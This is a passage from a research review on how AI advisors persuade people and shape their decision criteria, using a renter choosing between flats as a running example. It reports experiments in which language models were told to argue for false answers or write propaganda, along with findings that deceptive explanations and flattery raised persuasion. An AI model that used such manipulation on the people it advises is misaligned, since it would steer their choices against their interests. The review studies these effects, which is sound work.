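|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

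The debaters had chosen the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They trailed the AI systems in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and by 4.1 after it. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years.

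Speed and volume seem to explain much of this lead. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made an AI system write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far they shifted opinions. Counting only accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent.

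The limits also changed the length and speed of the replies, so these figures don't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several possible explanations for the pattern. Each claim may add a little to the effect, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to contain an argument that a particular person finds convincing.

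That last possibility would help to explain how people take up new criteria. Suppose each claim has a 3 per cent chance of raising something the listener had overlooked and would accept. The chance of at least one such claim would be 31 per cent with 12 claims and 68 per cent with 37. An advisor that could mention almost everything wouldn't need to know what the renter had forgotten. The AI systems' lead was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), which fits this idea, but that could also be because people who know less are less able to argue back.

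The study can't separate new criteria from new facts. Its measure counts a claim about a policy's cost the same way whether or not the listener had been thinking about cost. The measure also leaves out part of what an advisor does when it proposes a goal criterion, because nobody can fact-check a statement like "you should care about quiet".

### Evidence against a conspiracy theory

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports a more recent series of experiments that tested which parts of a conversation with an AI system mattered. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI system then argued against it. The first experiment compared the usual conversation with several variations, five of which show what the system's arguments contributed.

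| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the system to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told it to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warned participants that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment, a single message written for the participant's own theory had an estimated 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation, so most of the effect didn't depend on arguing back and forth.

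The short replies contained about a third fewer factual claims (17.7 per conversation against 26.2), with no sign of a smaller effect. This is compatible with the finding that more claims persuade better. In the policy experiments, cutting the claims by two-thirds reduced the AI system's effect by 4.2 points. If each halving reduces the effect by about the same amount, a cut of one-third should reduce it by only about 1.5 points, and Costello and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

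The researchers also asked participants in the second experiment whether they had heard many arguments against their theory before. If new arguments are what change minds, participants who had heard many should have changed their beliefs less, but the researchers found no reliable difference. This is fairly weak evidence against a large role for novelty, because someone may have heard many arguments against a theory without having heard the ones the system used, and the researchers didn't measure how familiar those were. People who had found earlier counter-arguments unconvincing did change their beliefs less.

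Most of the system's claims were new evidence on a question of fact, but some came close to new predictive criteria. For instance, it pointed out that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for more than 50 years. For someone who had only studied the photographs, the number of people who would have to stay silent is a new way to judge whether the story is plausible. Claims that drew out implications like this made up 4 per cent of the total in the first experiment and 16 per cent in the second, which used a newer model. The instruction to avoid evidence and reasoning removed both these claims and ordinary facts, so the experiment can't show whether these claims changed more minds than facts such as how the astronauts' flag stayed up.

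## Whether people can tell a relevant criterion from a merely convincing one

An advisor that makes dozens of claims in a few minutes will raise some criteria that matter and some that only sound relevant. To test whether people can tell the difference, researchers need a criterion known to be worthless. Consumer researchers invented such criteria in the 1990s, and in several experiments they told participants that the criterion made no difference.

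### Jackets with alpine down

Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto (1994), in *Meaningful Brands from Meaningless Differentiation*, had people rate eight down jackets, which covered every combination of two fill ratings, two cover materials and two kinds of stitching. One jacket had "alpine class" down, meaning goose feathers, and the other seven had "regular" down, meaning a mixture of goose and duck. Before rating the jackets, one group read that the age of the bird matters but the type of bird doesn't. These participants then said they had no preference between the two kinds of down, yet they still rated the alpine jacket higher because of its down.

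Under the weighted-sum model, an irrelevant feature shouldn't make an option more attractive, because a criterion with a weight of zero adds nothing to the total. Carpenter and colleagues thought uniqueness itself created value. A feature found in only one option attracts attention and simplifies the choice, and people may assume a manufacturer would offer it only if it improved the product.

Broniarczyk and Gershoff (1997), in *Meaningless Differentiation Revisited*, repeated the experiment with 240 students and varied the labels. The table shows the average rating of the jacket that stood out, on a scale from 0 (a student's least preferred jacket) to 100 (the most preferred). Students who read the warning also learned which cover material was better. This changed their ratings generally, so each figure is best compared with the top row of its own column.

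| What students read about the down | No warning | Warning that the type of bird is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 36 |
| This jacket alpine, the others regular | 54 | 54 |
| This jacket regular, the others alpine | 3 | 15 |
| This jacket goose, the others duck | 34 | 45 |
| This jacket duck, the others goose | 22 | 29 |

Even after the warning, the "alpine down" label added 18 points. Uniqueness alone can't explain this, because a jacket that stood out by having regular down lost about 20 points, so the label also had to sound good.

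The warning worked better for goose and duck, where neither rating differed reliably from the top row. Broniarczyk and Gershoff argue that a statement about birds counters the idea that goose feathers are better, but doesn't affect the thoughts of mountains and skiing that "alpine" brings to mind. A correction may therefore remove only the inference it addresses. But each group had about 24 students, so the nine points that goose down added could also be a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

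Among the 14 students who had read the warning and afterwards rated alpine down no better than regular, alpine down raised the jacket's rating by only 1.5 points. The warned students who still valued alpine down seem mostly to have been those who hadn't fully believed the warning. But Carpenter and colleagues had found the effect even among people who reported no preference for alpine down, and 14 students are too few to settle which result is right.

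Neither experiment involved an AI system, but the criterion was probably new to many participants. The students in the second experiment came from the American southwest and, according to Broniarczyk and Gershoff, were unfamiliar with down jackets, so most probably had no opinion about feathers.

### When a worthless criterion decides the choice

In a follow-up study, Broniarczyk and Gershoff told all participants that the type of bird was irrelevant and had them choose between two jackets. When the jackets were otherwise identical, 19 of 26 participants chose the one with alpine or goose down, although eight of the 26 mentioned that the down didn't matter. When that jacket also had worse stitching, which had been the least important of the relevant features in the first study, 26 of 28 chose the other one.

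So once people knew that the criterion was worthless, they used it almost only to break ties. This does no harm if the options are equally good and cost the same. A renter choosing between two flats with the same rent and commute could reasonably pick by the colour of the front door. But if she decides because of an advisor's irrelevant remark, she may stop looking for a difference she would care about, such as a bar downstairs.

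The tie-breaking fits a broader argument in *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) that people facing a hard choice look for reasons that would justify it to themselves and others. The paper describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic in which participants filled in a missing amount to make two gift packages of cash and coupons equally attractive to them. A week later they had to choose between the two, and 88 per cent picked the package that was better on the component they considered more important. If the packages were really equal, about half should have done so. The participants seem to have wanted a reason for their choice, and they could find one in the component that mattered more to them.

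The same search for reasons can lead people to reject an option. Simonson, Carmon and O'Curry (1994), in *Experimental Evidence on the Negative Effect of Product Features and Sales Promotions*, tested promotions that companies had used. One offered buyers of Pillsbury cake mix a Doughboy Collector's Plate for $6.19. The plate was optional, so the offer couldn't make the cake mix worse. Yet in three studies, people who saw little or no value in such an extra became less likely to choose the product it was offered with. If enough customers react this way, a promotion can reduce a brand's sales.

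Simonson and colleagues considered five other explanations and concluded that the extra gives people a reason not to buy. This happens when people are unsure how good the products are and what they want, and when they think others could criticise the choice. A shopper who takes the cake mix with the plate might seem to have fallen for a gimmick.

Brown and Carpenter (2000), in *Why Is the Trivial Important?*, reconcile the two patterns. They argue that people give weight to a trivial attribute when it helps them complete a choice, and treat it as an advantage or a drawback depending on which better justifies picking a single option. Suppose one of three similar shampoos contains silk, which does nothing for hair. Treating silk as an advantage singles out that shampoo. If two of the three contain silk, treating it as a drawback singles out the one without it. The same attribute can therefore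 help or hurt a product, depending on the alternatives. Two experiments supported this account.

The wording of the question can also matter. Shafir and colleagues describe 170 people who read about two parents in a custody dispute. One parent was average in every respect, while the other had a very close relationship with the child and a good income, but also health problems and a job with a lot of travel. The second parent was chosen by 64 per cent when the question was who should get custody, and by 55 per cent when it was who should be denied it. People seem to look for advantages when choosing and for faults when rejecting. A renter who asks an AI system which flat to take may therefore give quietness a different weight from one who asks which flat to reject.

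This suggests that people can ignore an irrelevant criterion if someone tells them it is irrelevant and they have something better to base their decision on, but an AI advisor that argues for such a criterion won't warn them.

### Advisors that were always right or always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people judge a chatbot's arguments when nobody tells them which ones are bad. They wrote 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. In one, participants had to decide which would be smoother, a billiard ball or an exact model of the Earth of the same size. In another, they had to work out on which day a sourdough starter that doubles daily would be half the size it reaches on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. Participants got about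 half the questions right, no better than guessing.

After answering alone, each participant discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. The advisor was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. On the first four questions, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time and an unhelpful one never did. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others didn't. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often it changed the participant's mind on that question.

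| Experiment | Participant's view of the fifth question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students in all) | Sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (263 adults in all), AI advisor | Mostly sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
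| 4, human advisor | Mostly sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants' trust in the advisor started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. With feedback, they learned to discount an advisor that kept getting things wrong, though not completely. In the first experiment, an advisor that had been wrong all four times still persuaded 61 per cent of people who were unsure of their answer. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent in the third experiment could be chance.

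The 67 per cent in the third experiment is worrying for a different reason. The advisor argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question in every group, so two-thirds of participants gave up a right answer they had been sure of. They had seen the advisor proved right four times in a row, but that feedback did little to help them see that this argument was bad.

Participants sometimes noticed bad arguments. Among those who got no feedback and disagreed with the advisor on the first four questions of the same experiment, it persuaded 81 per cent when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people whose advisor had argued only for falsehoods followed it just as readily on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep an answer, but not sure enough to conclude the advisor was unreliable.

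Even participants who knew that the advisor kept making mistakes couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, they thought it about as likely that the unhelpful advisor was misinformed (5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The distinction matters to a renter because an advisor with poor data on noise will make mistakes in both directions, while one that works for B's landlord will keep making mistakes in B's favour.

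The study is indirect evidence about new criteria because Jones and colleagues didn't separate them from new facts or calculations. Some arguments must have drawn attention to considerations participants had missed, such as the height of Everest compared with the width of the Earth. Participants also earned nothing for a right answer, and the researchers measured their views only immediately after each conversation.

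### How much the truth helps

Jones and colleagues found that AI advisors were somewhat more convincing when they argued for the truth. Across the trials in which the advisor's record couldn't influence the result, advisors who argued for the truth changed the minds of 81 per cent of the people who disagreed with them, compared with 71 per cent when they argued for a falsehood.

In the researchers' statistical model, this advantage grew from about one percentage point for someone who was 50 per cent confident in an answer to about 17 points for someone who was 90 per cent confident. Most of it came from people who were right and became harder to mislead as their confidence rose. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People also usually ask for advice about things they are unsure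 of, where the advantage was smallest.

People seemed to need a conversation to tell true answers from false ones. When the advisor stated an answer without reasons, people who got no feedback accepted false answers about as often as true ones (32 against 25 per cent). An advisor who gives reasons can make mistakes that a listener can catch. On the sourdough question, for example, the model that had to argue for day 5 conceded in 54 per cent of conversations. Most false answers were easier to defend, and models conceded in only 8 per cent of the conversations in which they argued for one.

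In the fourth experiment, some participants discussed the questions with another person who was told to argue for an assigned answer. Across all conversations, including those where the advisor and participant agreed from the start, participants ended up with the advisor's answer 83 per cent of the time with an AI system and 65 per cent of the time with a person. On the final question, human advisors succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. For AI systems, the figures were 78 and 63 per cent.

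People seem to be worse than AI systems at making a false answer convincing, but the difference could be due to chance. The human advisors also weren't experts. They often knew no more about the question than the person they were advising, and they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations even when arguing for the right answer. A knowledgeable friend might do better.

In the first three experiments, people whose questionnaire answers indicated that they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to persuade. People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were not. If the same is true of advice about flats, being willing to work through the advisor's argument may protect someone more than having rented before.

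### What makes an explanation convincing

Danry and colleagues (2025) found that when a language model explained its verdict on a news headline, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, which weakened the deception.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems. For one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43 per cent of the time, and their final answers were right 82 per cent of the time.

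The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation. They calculated how well each feature alone predicted whether the AI system was right, and how well it predicted whether the team chose that explanation. The table shows some of the strongest predictors.

| What the feature predicted | Feature of the explanation | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | Shows an understanding of the question | 76% |
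| A correct answer | Reasoning hangs together | 72% |
| The team's choice | Contains quotations | 70% |
| The team's choice | Similarity in meaning | 66% |
| The team's choice | Shared words | 63% |

A randomly chosen AI system was right 59 per cent of the time, so even the best feature was only moderately useful. Still, the teams tended to choose explanations by surface features of the text, while the better signs of a correct answer were in the reasoning. Whether the explanation pointed to evidence in the question was the only feature in the top six on both lists. In one case, a system that was 95 per cent confident supported a team's own answer. The players switched to the answer of the other system, which was 80 per cent confident, because its explanation cited the text of the question, and that answer was correct.

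These are correlations from a small group of players, and a language model rated the quality of the reasoning. The players may also have liked quotations because quotations often point to evidence. The researchers coded the recordings and judged that explanations guided only 4 per cent of decisions to revise an answer, while agreement between the AI systems guided 55 per cent and the players' own knowledge 35 per cent. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5 per cent of the time.

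Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with success. When the advisor's opening message flattered the participant, its odds of winning the participant over were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for how the participant had begun the conversation. Flattery has no bearing on whether a claim such as "the Earth is smoother than a billiard ball" is true, though this result too is a correlation.

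The trivia questions tested fairly directly whether people can pick out good explanations, but only indirectly how they judge new criteria. The renter would be doing the equivalent if she accepted quietness because the advisor quoted her own words, without asking how quietness connects to anything she wants. An advisor can easily produce such a quotation for any criterion.

### When people open the evidence

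A listener who can't judge an argument on its own can look at the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied when people do this. Their 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill can never produce as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict, a degree of certainty and, for two-thirds of participants, a written explanation. Participants could click to read the two documents behind the verdict. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

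The system was right about half the claims. Participants used its verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent of the time when it was wrong, with no reliable difference between those who had an explanation and those who didn't. People read less when they had an explanation. In the two groups that had one, 55 and 57 per cent opened every document, compared with 83 per cent of those without. Participants with an explanation said they went to the documents when it seemed flawed or incomplete.

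Whether participants checked therefore depended partly on whether the explanation made them suspicious, and a convincing but misleading explanation would not. Participants who trusted the system more also relied more on its explanations (a modest correlation of 0.26) and less on the documents (−0.29), so the people who most needed to check were somewhat less likely to do so.

Even so, these participants checked far more than people in earlier studies that gave links to outside websites, where only 10 to 28 per cent clicked on any. Warren and colleagues had put the documents one click away on the same page, in a task about checking claims. They had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable, although numbers, like the quotations in the trivia tournament, are easy to add to a weak argument.

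The study dealt with facts rather than criteria, but it suggests that an advisor could show the evidence for a new predictive criterion beside the claim, where the user is likely to look at it. For example, the advisor could show the investor sales records when it tells her that quiet flats hold their value, and show the renter measurements of the noise from the bar.

### Criteria that no result can test

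Feedback worked in Jones and colleagues' experiments because it was immediate and unambiguous. Teams in the trivia tournament could see how the AI systems performed, and they also got better at choosing between two systems that disagreed. They picked the right one 27 per cent of the time in early rounds and 75 per cent later, though the questions changed from round to round.

An investor who adopts a bad predictive criterion gets much poorer feedback than this. She may wait five years for a sale, and the price will depend on interest rates and the state of the kitchen as well as on noise. Suppose quietness has no predictive value, and each quiet flat she buys has an even chance of beating her forecast. If she buys four, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four will beat it, which would make the criterion look excellent. She also sees the results only for the flats she bought. She does get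 some feedback, though, and she can also look at other people's sales.

The renter gets some feedback too if she takes flat A, because she will find out whether the bar is loud and whether it wakes her. If she follows the advice and takes flat B, she won't find out even that. Either way, she won't find out whether she was right to give quietness a fifth of the total weight or should have cared more about the rent. If people learn to distrust an advisor mainly by seeing it proved wrong, an advisor that recommends bad goal criteria could keep their trust indefinitely.

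This is an inference, because every question in these studies had a right answer. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results apply to subjects such as ethics and politics, where people hold strong views that are part of their identity. Many people are surer of their values than of how smooth the Earth is, and people who were sure were harder to mislead. People can also reject a goal that doesn't appeal to them before seeing any result, as the business students did when they gave a low rating to the bogus criterion about mentoring. But an advisor trying to steer someone will choose a criterion that appeals to that person.

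A good record on factual questions might make this worse. In the third experiment, the people most likely to give up a correct answer were those who had just seen their advisor proved right four times. A renter who has found an AI system reliable about bus times and deposits for months may be just as ready to accept its view of how much quiet should matter to her, even though its accuracy on those facts is no evidence that this view is right.

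## Whether decisions improve when AI argues for its advice

An AI system can recommend flat B with or without explaining about the bar and the courtyard. Researchers test whether such explanations improve choices by giving people recommendations and showing the reasons to only some of them. They need right answers to score the choices against, so almost all the evidence comes from forecasts and price estimates, which resemble the investor's problem more than the renter's.

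Accuracy alone doesn't show how well people judge advice. When there are two options, a person can be right by following right advice or by overriding wrong advice. If the system is right in a share p of cases, then

accuracy = p × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − p) × (share of wrong advice overridden)

Suppose an AI system is right 75 per cent of the time, and a person follows 70 per cent of its right advice and overrides 40 per cent of its wrong advice. Her accuracy is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 40, or 62.5 per cent. If written reasons make her follow all advice 10 points more often, right or wrong, her accuracy rises to 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30, or 67.5 per cent, though she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the system were right only half the time, the same change would not improve her accuracy.

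### Stories about students and salaries

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues gave 320 participants one of two prediction tasks. Half predicted whether secondary school students would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether adults earned more than $108,000 a year. Participants saw a table of about a dozen facts on each person and a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw nothing else. Three other groups also read a narrative explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write neutrally for one group, persuasively for another, and in the style of propaganda with logical fallacies for the third. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

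The model could interpret almost anything in the table favourably. One woman worked only 28 hours a week, which might seem to make a high income less likely. The neutral explanation was that an executive's bonuses and stock options made up for the short hours, while in the propaganda version the short hours were "a strategic choice".

None of the explanations reliably changed participants' accuracy. Participants followed the predictions more often when they read a neutral explanation, and probably also when they read a persuasive one, but the propaganda style had less effect. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Every group followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so participants had some ability to tell them apart. But the explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones.

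The experiment detected no change in accuracy, but a study of this size could easily miss a small gain from people agreeing with the AI more often. GPT-4o was right about 70 per cent of the time, so if the explanations made people follow its predictions five percentage points more often, whether right or wrong, accuracy would rise by only two points. There was no sign that participants' judgement improved. Between 30 and 31 per cent of participants did better than the AI system when they saw bare predictions or neutral explanations, compared with 23 to 24 per cent for the two persuasive styles, though this difference could be due to chance.

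The explanations used facts from the table, which every participant could see, and added general claims about why those facts mattered, such as the one about executives' bonuses. They could therefore give someone a reason to use a fact she had neglected. In one propaganda version, a student who had picked a school close to home would have a short journey and so more time to study. That would come close to a new predictive criterion for someone who had skipped that line of the table. The paper doesn't report which facts people were already using, so the result is mainly about persuasion in general.

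### Screening ideas for health projects

Written reasons also increased agreement without improving decisions in a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations entered in a real competition. Some decided alone, some saw an AI system's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators who had AI advice were 19 per cent more likely to agree with it, especially when the advice was to reject an idea.

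Both groups with AI advice made better decisions than people working alone. The rationale further increased agreement with the AI but didn't improve the decisions. Lane and colleagues also found signs that it led people to reject more unconventional ideas with high potential. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a panel of human experts had favoured the ideas that screeners wrongly rejected. "Wrongly" therefore means that a screener disagreed with the experts, and nobody yet knows how the projects would have turned out.

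The conclusions of this research changed between versions. An earlier draft by Lane and colleagues, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes the design in more detail. The ideas were entries to a 2024 health equity competition run by MIT Solve, a platform for social entrepreneurs, and the advice came from OpenAI's GPT-4. The screeners were 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community. They judged each idea against a fixed list of criteria, including objective ones that they could check against facts and subjective ones that called for personal judgement.

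The draft's main findings were about how often people followed the advice. AI advice of either kind made screeners nine percentage points more likely to reject an idea. People followed advice to reject an idea on subjective criteria 12 points more often when they saw a rationale. The rationale made no difference when the advice was to pass an idea or to reject it on objective criteria. Experts and non-experts responded similarly. In the 2024 conference version, Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues concluded that AI could standardise decisions on objective criteria, while human oversight remained crucial for subjective ones. By 2025, they were arguing that the rationales can weaken this oversight.

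The AI system chose which criteria an idea had failed, but it could not add criteria to the fixed list. A subjective criterion can still be broad, as "comfort" is for a renter, so a rationale can raise a consideration under it that the screener had never thought of. This would explain the 12-point difference, but so would the simpler possibility that people could check the objective claims and had nothing to check the subjective ones against. The draft's mouse-tracking data offer some support for the simpler explanation. Screeners who clicked more on advice to reject an idea on objective grounds were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a rationale. They may have been examining the claims, or they may already have disagreed and been looking for reasons to override the advice.

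### Two experiments on used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result for explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the prices in 16 German listings were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and a combined verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Some participants also saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, and some saw a written explanation for each verdict. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time.

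| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Participants would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had followed every combined verdict, so all four groups overrode the system too often.

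Averaged across the two displays, explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Mishra and colleagues warn against reading these results as better discernment. The gap between the shares of right and wrong advice that people followed was 9.9 points without explanations and 12.3 points with them, an increase well within what chance could produce. The study was also less able to detect a change in how people handled wrong advice, because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, compared with 12 right ones.

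The separate verdicts had a clearer drawback. They raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.8 to 74.7 per cent, but cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. The whole effect came from listings where the two verdicts agreed. There, participants who saw the separate verdicts overrode only 25.0 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw just the combined verdict. Yet the researchers had arranged the listings so that the system was right equally often whether the two verdicts agreed or not. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. A renter could make the same mistake by treating an advisor's two arguments for flat B, first its quiet and then its light, as independent opinions.

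These effects would matter more with a less accurate system. If people reacted the same way whatever the system's accuracy, explanations would help as long as it was right more than about a third of the time, but the separate verdicts would help only if it was right more than 55 per cent of the time.

The explanations could refer only to what the photographs and specifications showed. An explanation might point out a worn seat that a buyer had missed, but if the buyer already cared about the car's condition, this would correct their assessment of it rather than give them a new criterion.

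*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined why explanations might both help and harm. Its 200 participants judged whether 12 cars were worth more or less than $15,000, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. Half also saw a feature-based explanation. The researchers altered some of the data to make the system wrong half the time, and gave no feedback. On average, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times and a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times.

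Participants later rated the system as more transparent when it gave explanations. In the study's statistical model, perceived transparency had a direct effect of −0.255 on switches to a wrong answer, which suggests that people who understood the advice were better at resisting it. But people who found the system transparent also rated it as more competent, which added 0.211, and more responsible for the results, which added 0.217, so the net effect was an increase of 0.173. None of these three effects on its own was reliable for switches to a right answer.

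However, the study randomized only the explanations. The rest of the model depends on ratings people gave after making their decisions, and someone who had often deferred to the system may have rated it competent to justify deferring. The correlation between seeing explanations and switching to wrong answers was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. The study makes it plausible that the same explanation leads some people to examine the advice and others to defer to it, but it is weak evidence that explanations do harm on balance.

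Matschak and colleagues argue that people may think again when an explanation shows that the system relied on cues they had overlooked or never considered. But the researchers didn't ask which cues participants had been using, so the experiment can't test whether unfamiliar cues had this effect.

Older experiments also give little reason to expect a large benefit. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Mishra and colleagues, found that AI advice improved performance but that adding explanations had no detectable further effect. A later meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Both include little research on narrative explanations by language models, and no newer meta-analysis seems to cover them. Explanations can also reduce accuracy. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment,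 they led investors to give more weight to competitiveness and then turn down profitable borrowers.

### Evidence for and against each option

All the systems described so far argued for a single answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed an alternative called evaluative AI, which gives people the evidence for and against each option and need not recommend any of them. A doctor choosing between Covid, influenza and pneumonia could look up which symptoms support or count against each diagnosis. Miller intended this approach for fairly important, infrequent decisions, and accepted that recommendations may still work better when someone has to make a very large number of decisions.

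Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a system of this kind for house prices. For each feature of a house, it calculates

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature given this price range ÷ probability of the feature given any other price range)

Suppose 60 per cent of expensive houses have a fireplace and 20 per cent of other houses do. The ratio is 60/20, or 3, and its logarithm is positive, so a fireplace is evidence that a house is expensive. The ratio for having no fireplace is 40/80, or 0.5, and its logarithm is negative, so the lack of one is evidence against a high price. The system adds up the evidence from all the features. Le and colleagues suggest that users can also multiply each piece of evidence by its importance. For instance, a doctor assessing a possible skin cancer could give no weight to hair in the photograph, even if the system treats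 it as strong evidence.

In the main experiment, 302 participants judged whether 12 houses had low, medium or high prices. The system was wrong about half of them. Participants spread 100 points across the three price ranges to show how likely they thought each one was. The Brier score measures the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of an answer scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

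| What participants saw | Agreed when the system was wrong | Disagreed when the system was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommendation and the evidence behind it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence without the recommendation | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for and against all three price ranges | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

People who saw evidence on every price range made better estimates than the other two groups and took no longer. Compared with the group that saw recommendations, they agreed with the system 20.6 points less often when it was wrong and 6.6 points less often when it was right.

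Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 76 per cent of the time, the two changes would cancel out. Even that figure favours evaluative AI, because with three price ranges a person can reject the system's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. The benefit may therefore be due in large part to the test's design, in which half the advice was wrong.

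Balanced evidence also doesn't prevent mistakes when the evidence itself is misleading. In a smaller follow-up, where participants explained their answers, one expensive house had features that all pointed to a medium price. Everyone who saw the evidence on all three price ranges chose medium.

A second test had less encouraging results. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals, including age, education, smoking and height. Participants estimated how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus for accuracy. Afterwards, they described how they had decided. Always answering 50 per cent would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

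| Help | Brier score | Facts mentioned per participant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 3.08 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 2.01 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 1.69 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 1.89 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 1.59 |

The last group, which came closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. Each person made only four estimates, and the AI system was not much better than people working alone. About 63 per cent of the last group opened all the evidence for every individual. Kornowicz did not report separately how participants used right and wrong advice, so we can't tell whether the evidence reduced over-reliance as it had with house prices.

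The last column is more relevant to criteria. Every form of AI help led participants to mention fewer facts when they described their decisions, even when the help was a list of facts and what each one implied. They may have left more of the thinking to the system, as Kornowicz suggests. Or they may have used just as many facts but spent part of their answer describing the help. If the first explanation is right, an advisor that lists considerations to widen someone's view could narrow it instead.

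*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested similar designs with 290 people in Britain who looked for themes in text. Some had no help. Others had a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternative interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but had no recommendation. The researchers separately measured how well people could tell whether a theme was present and how readily they said it was. Accuracy depends on both, so two groups could be right equally often but make different kinds of mistakes.

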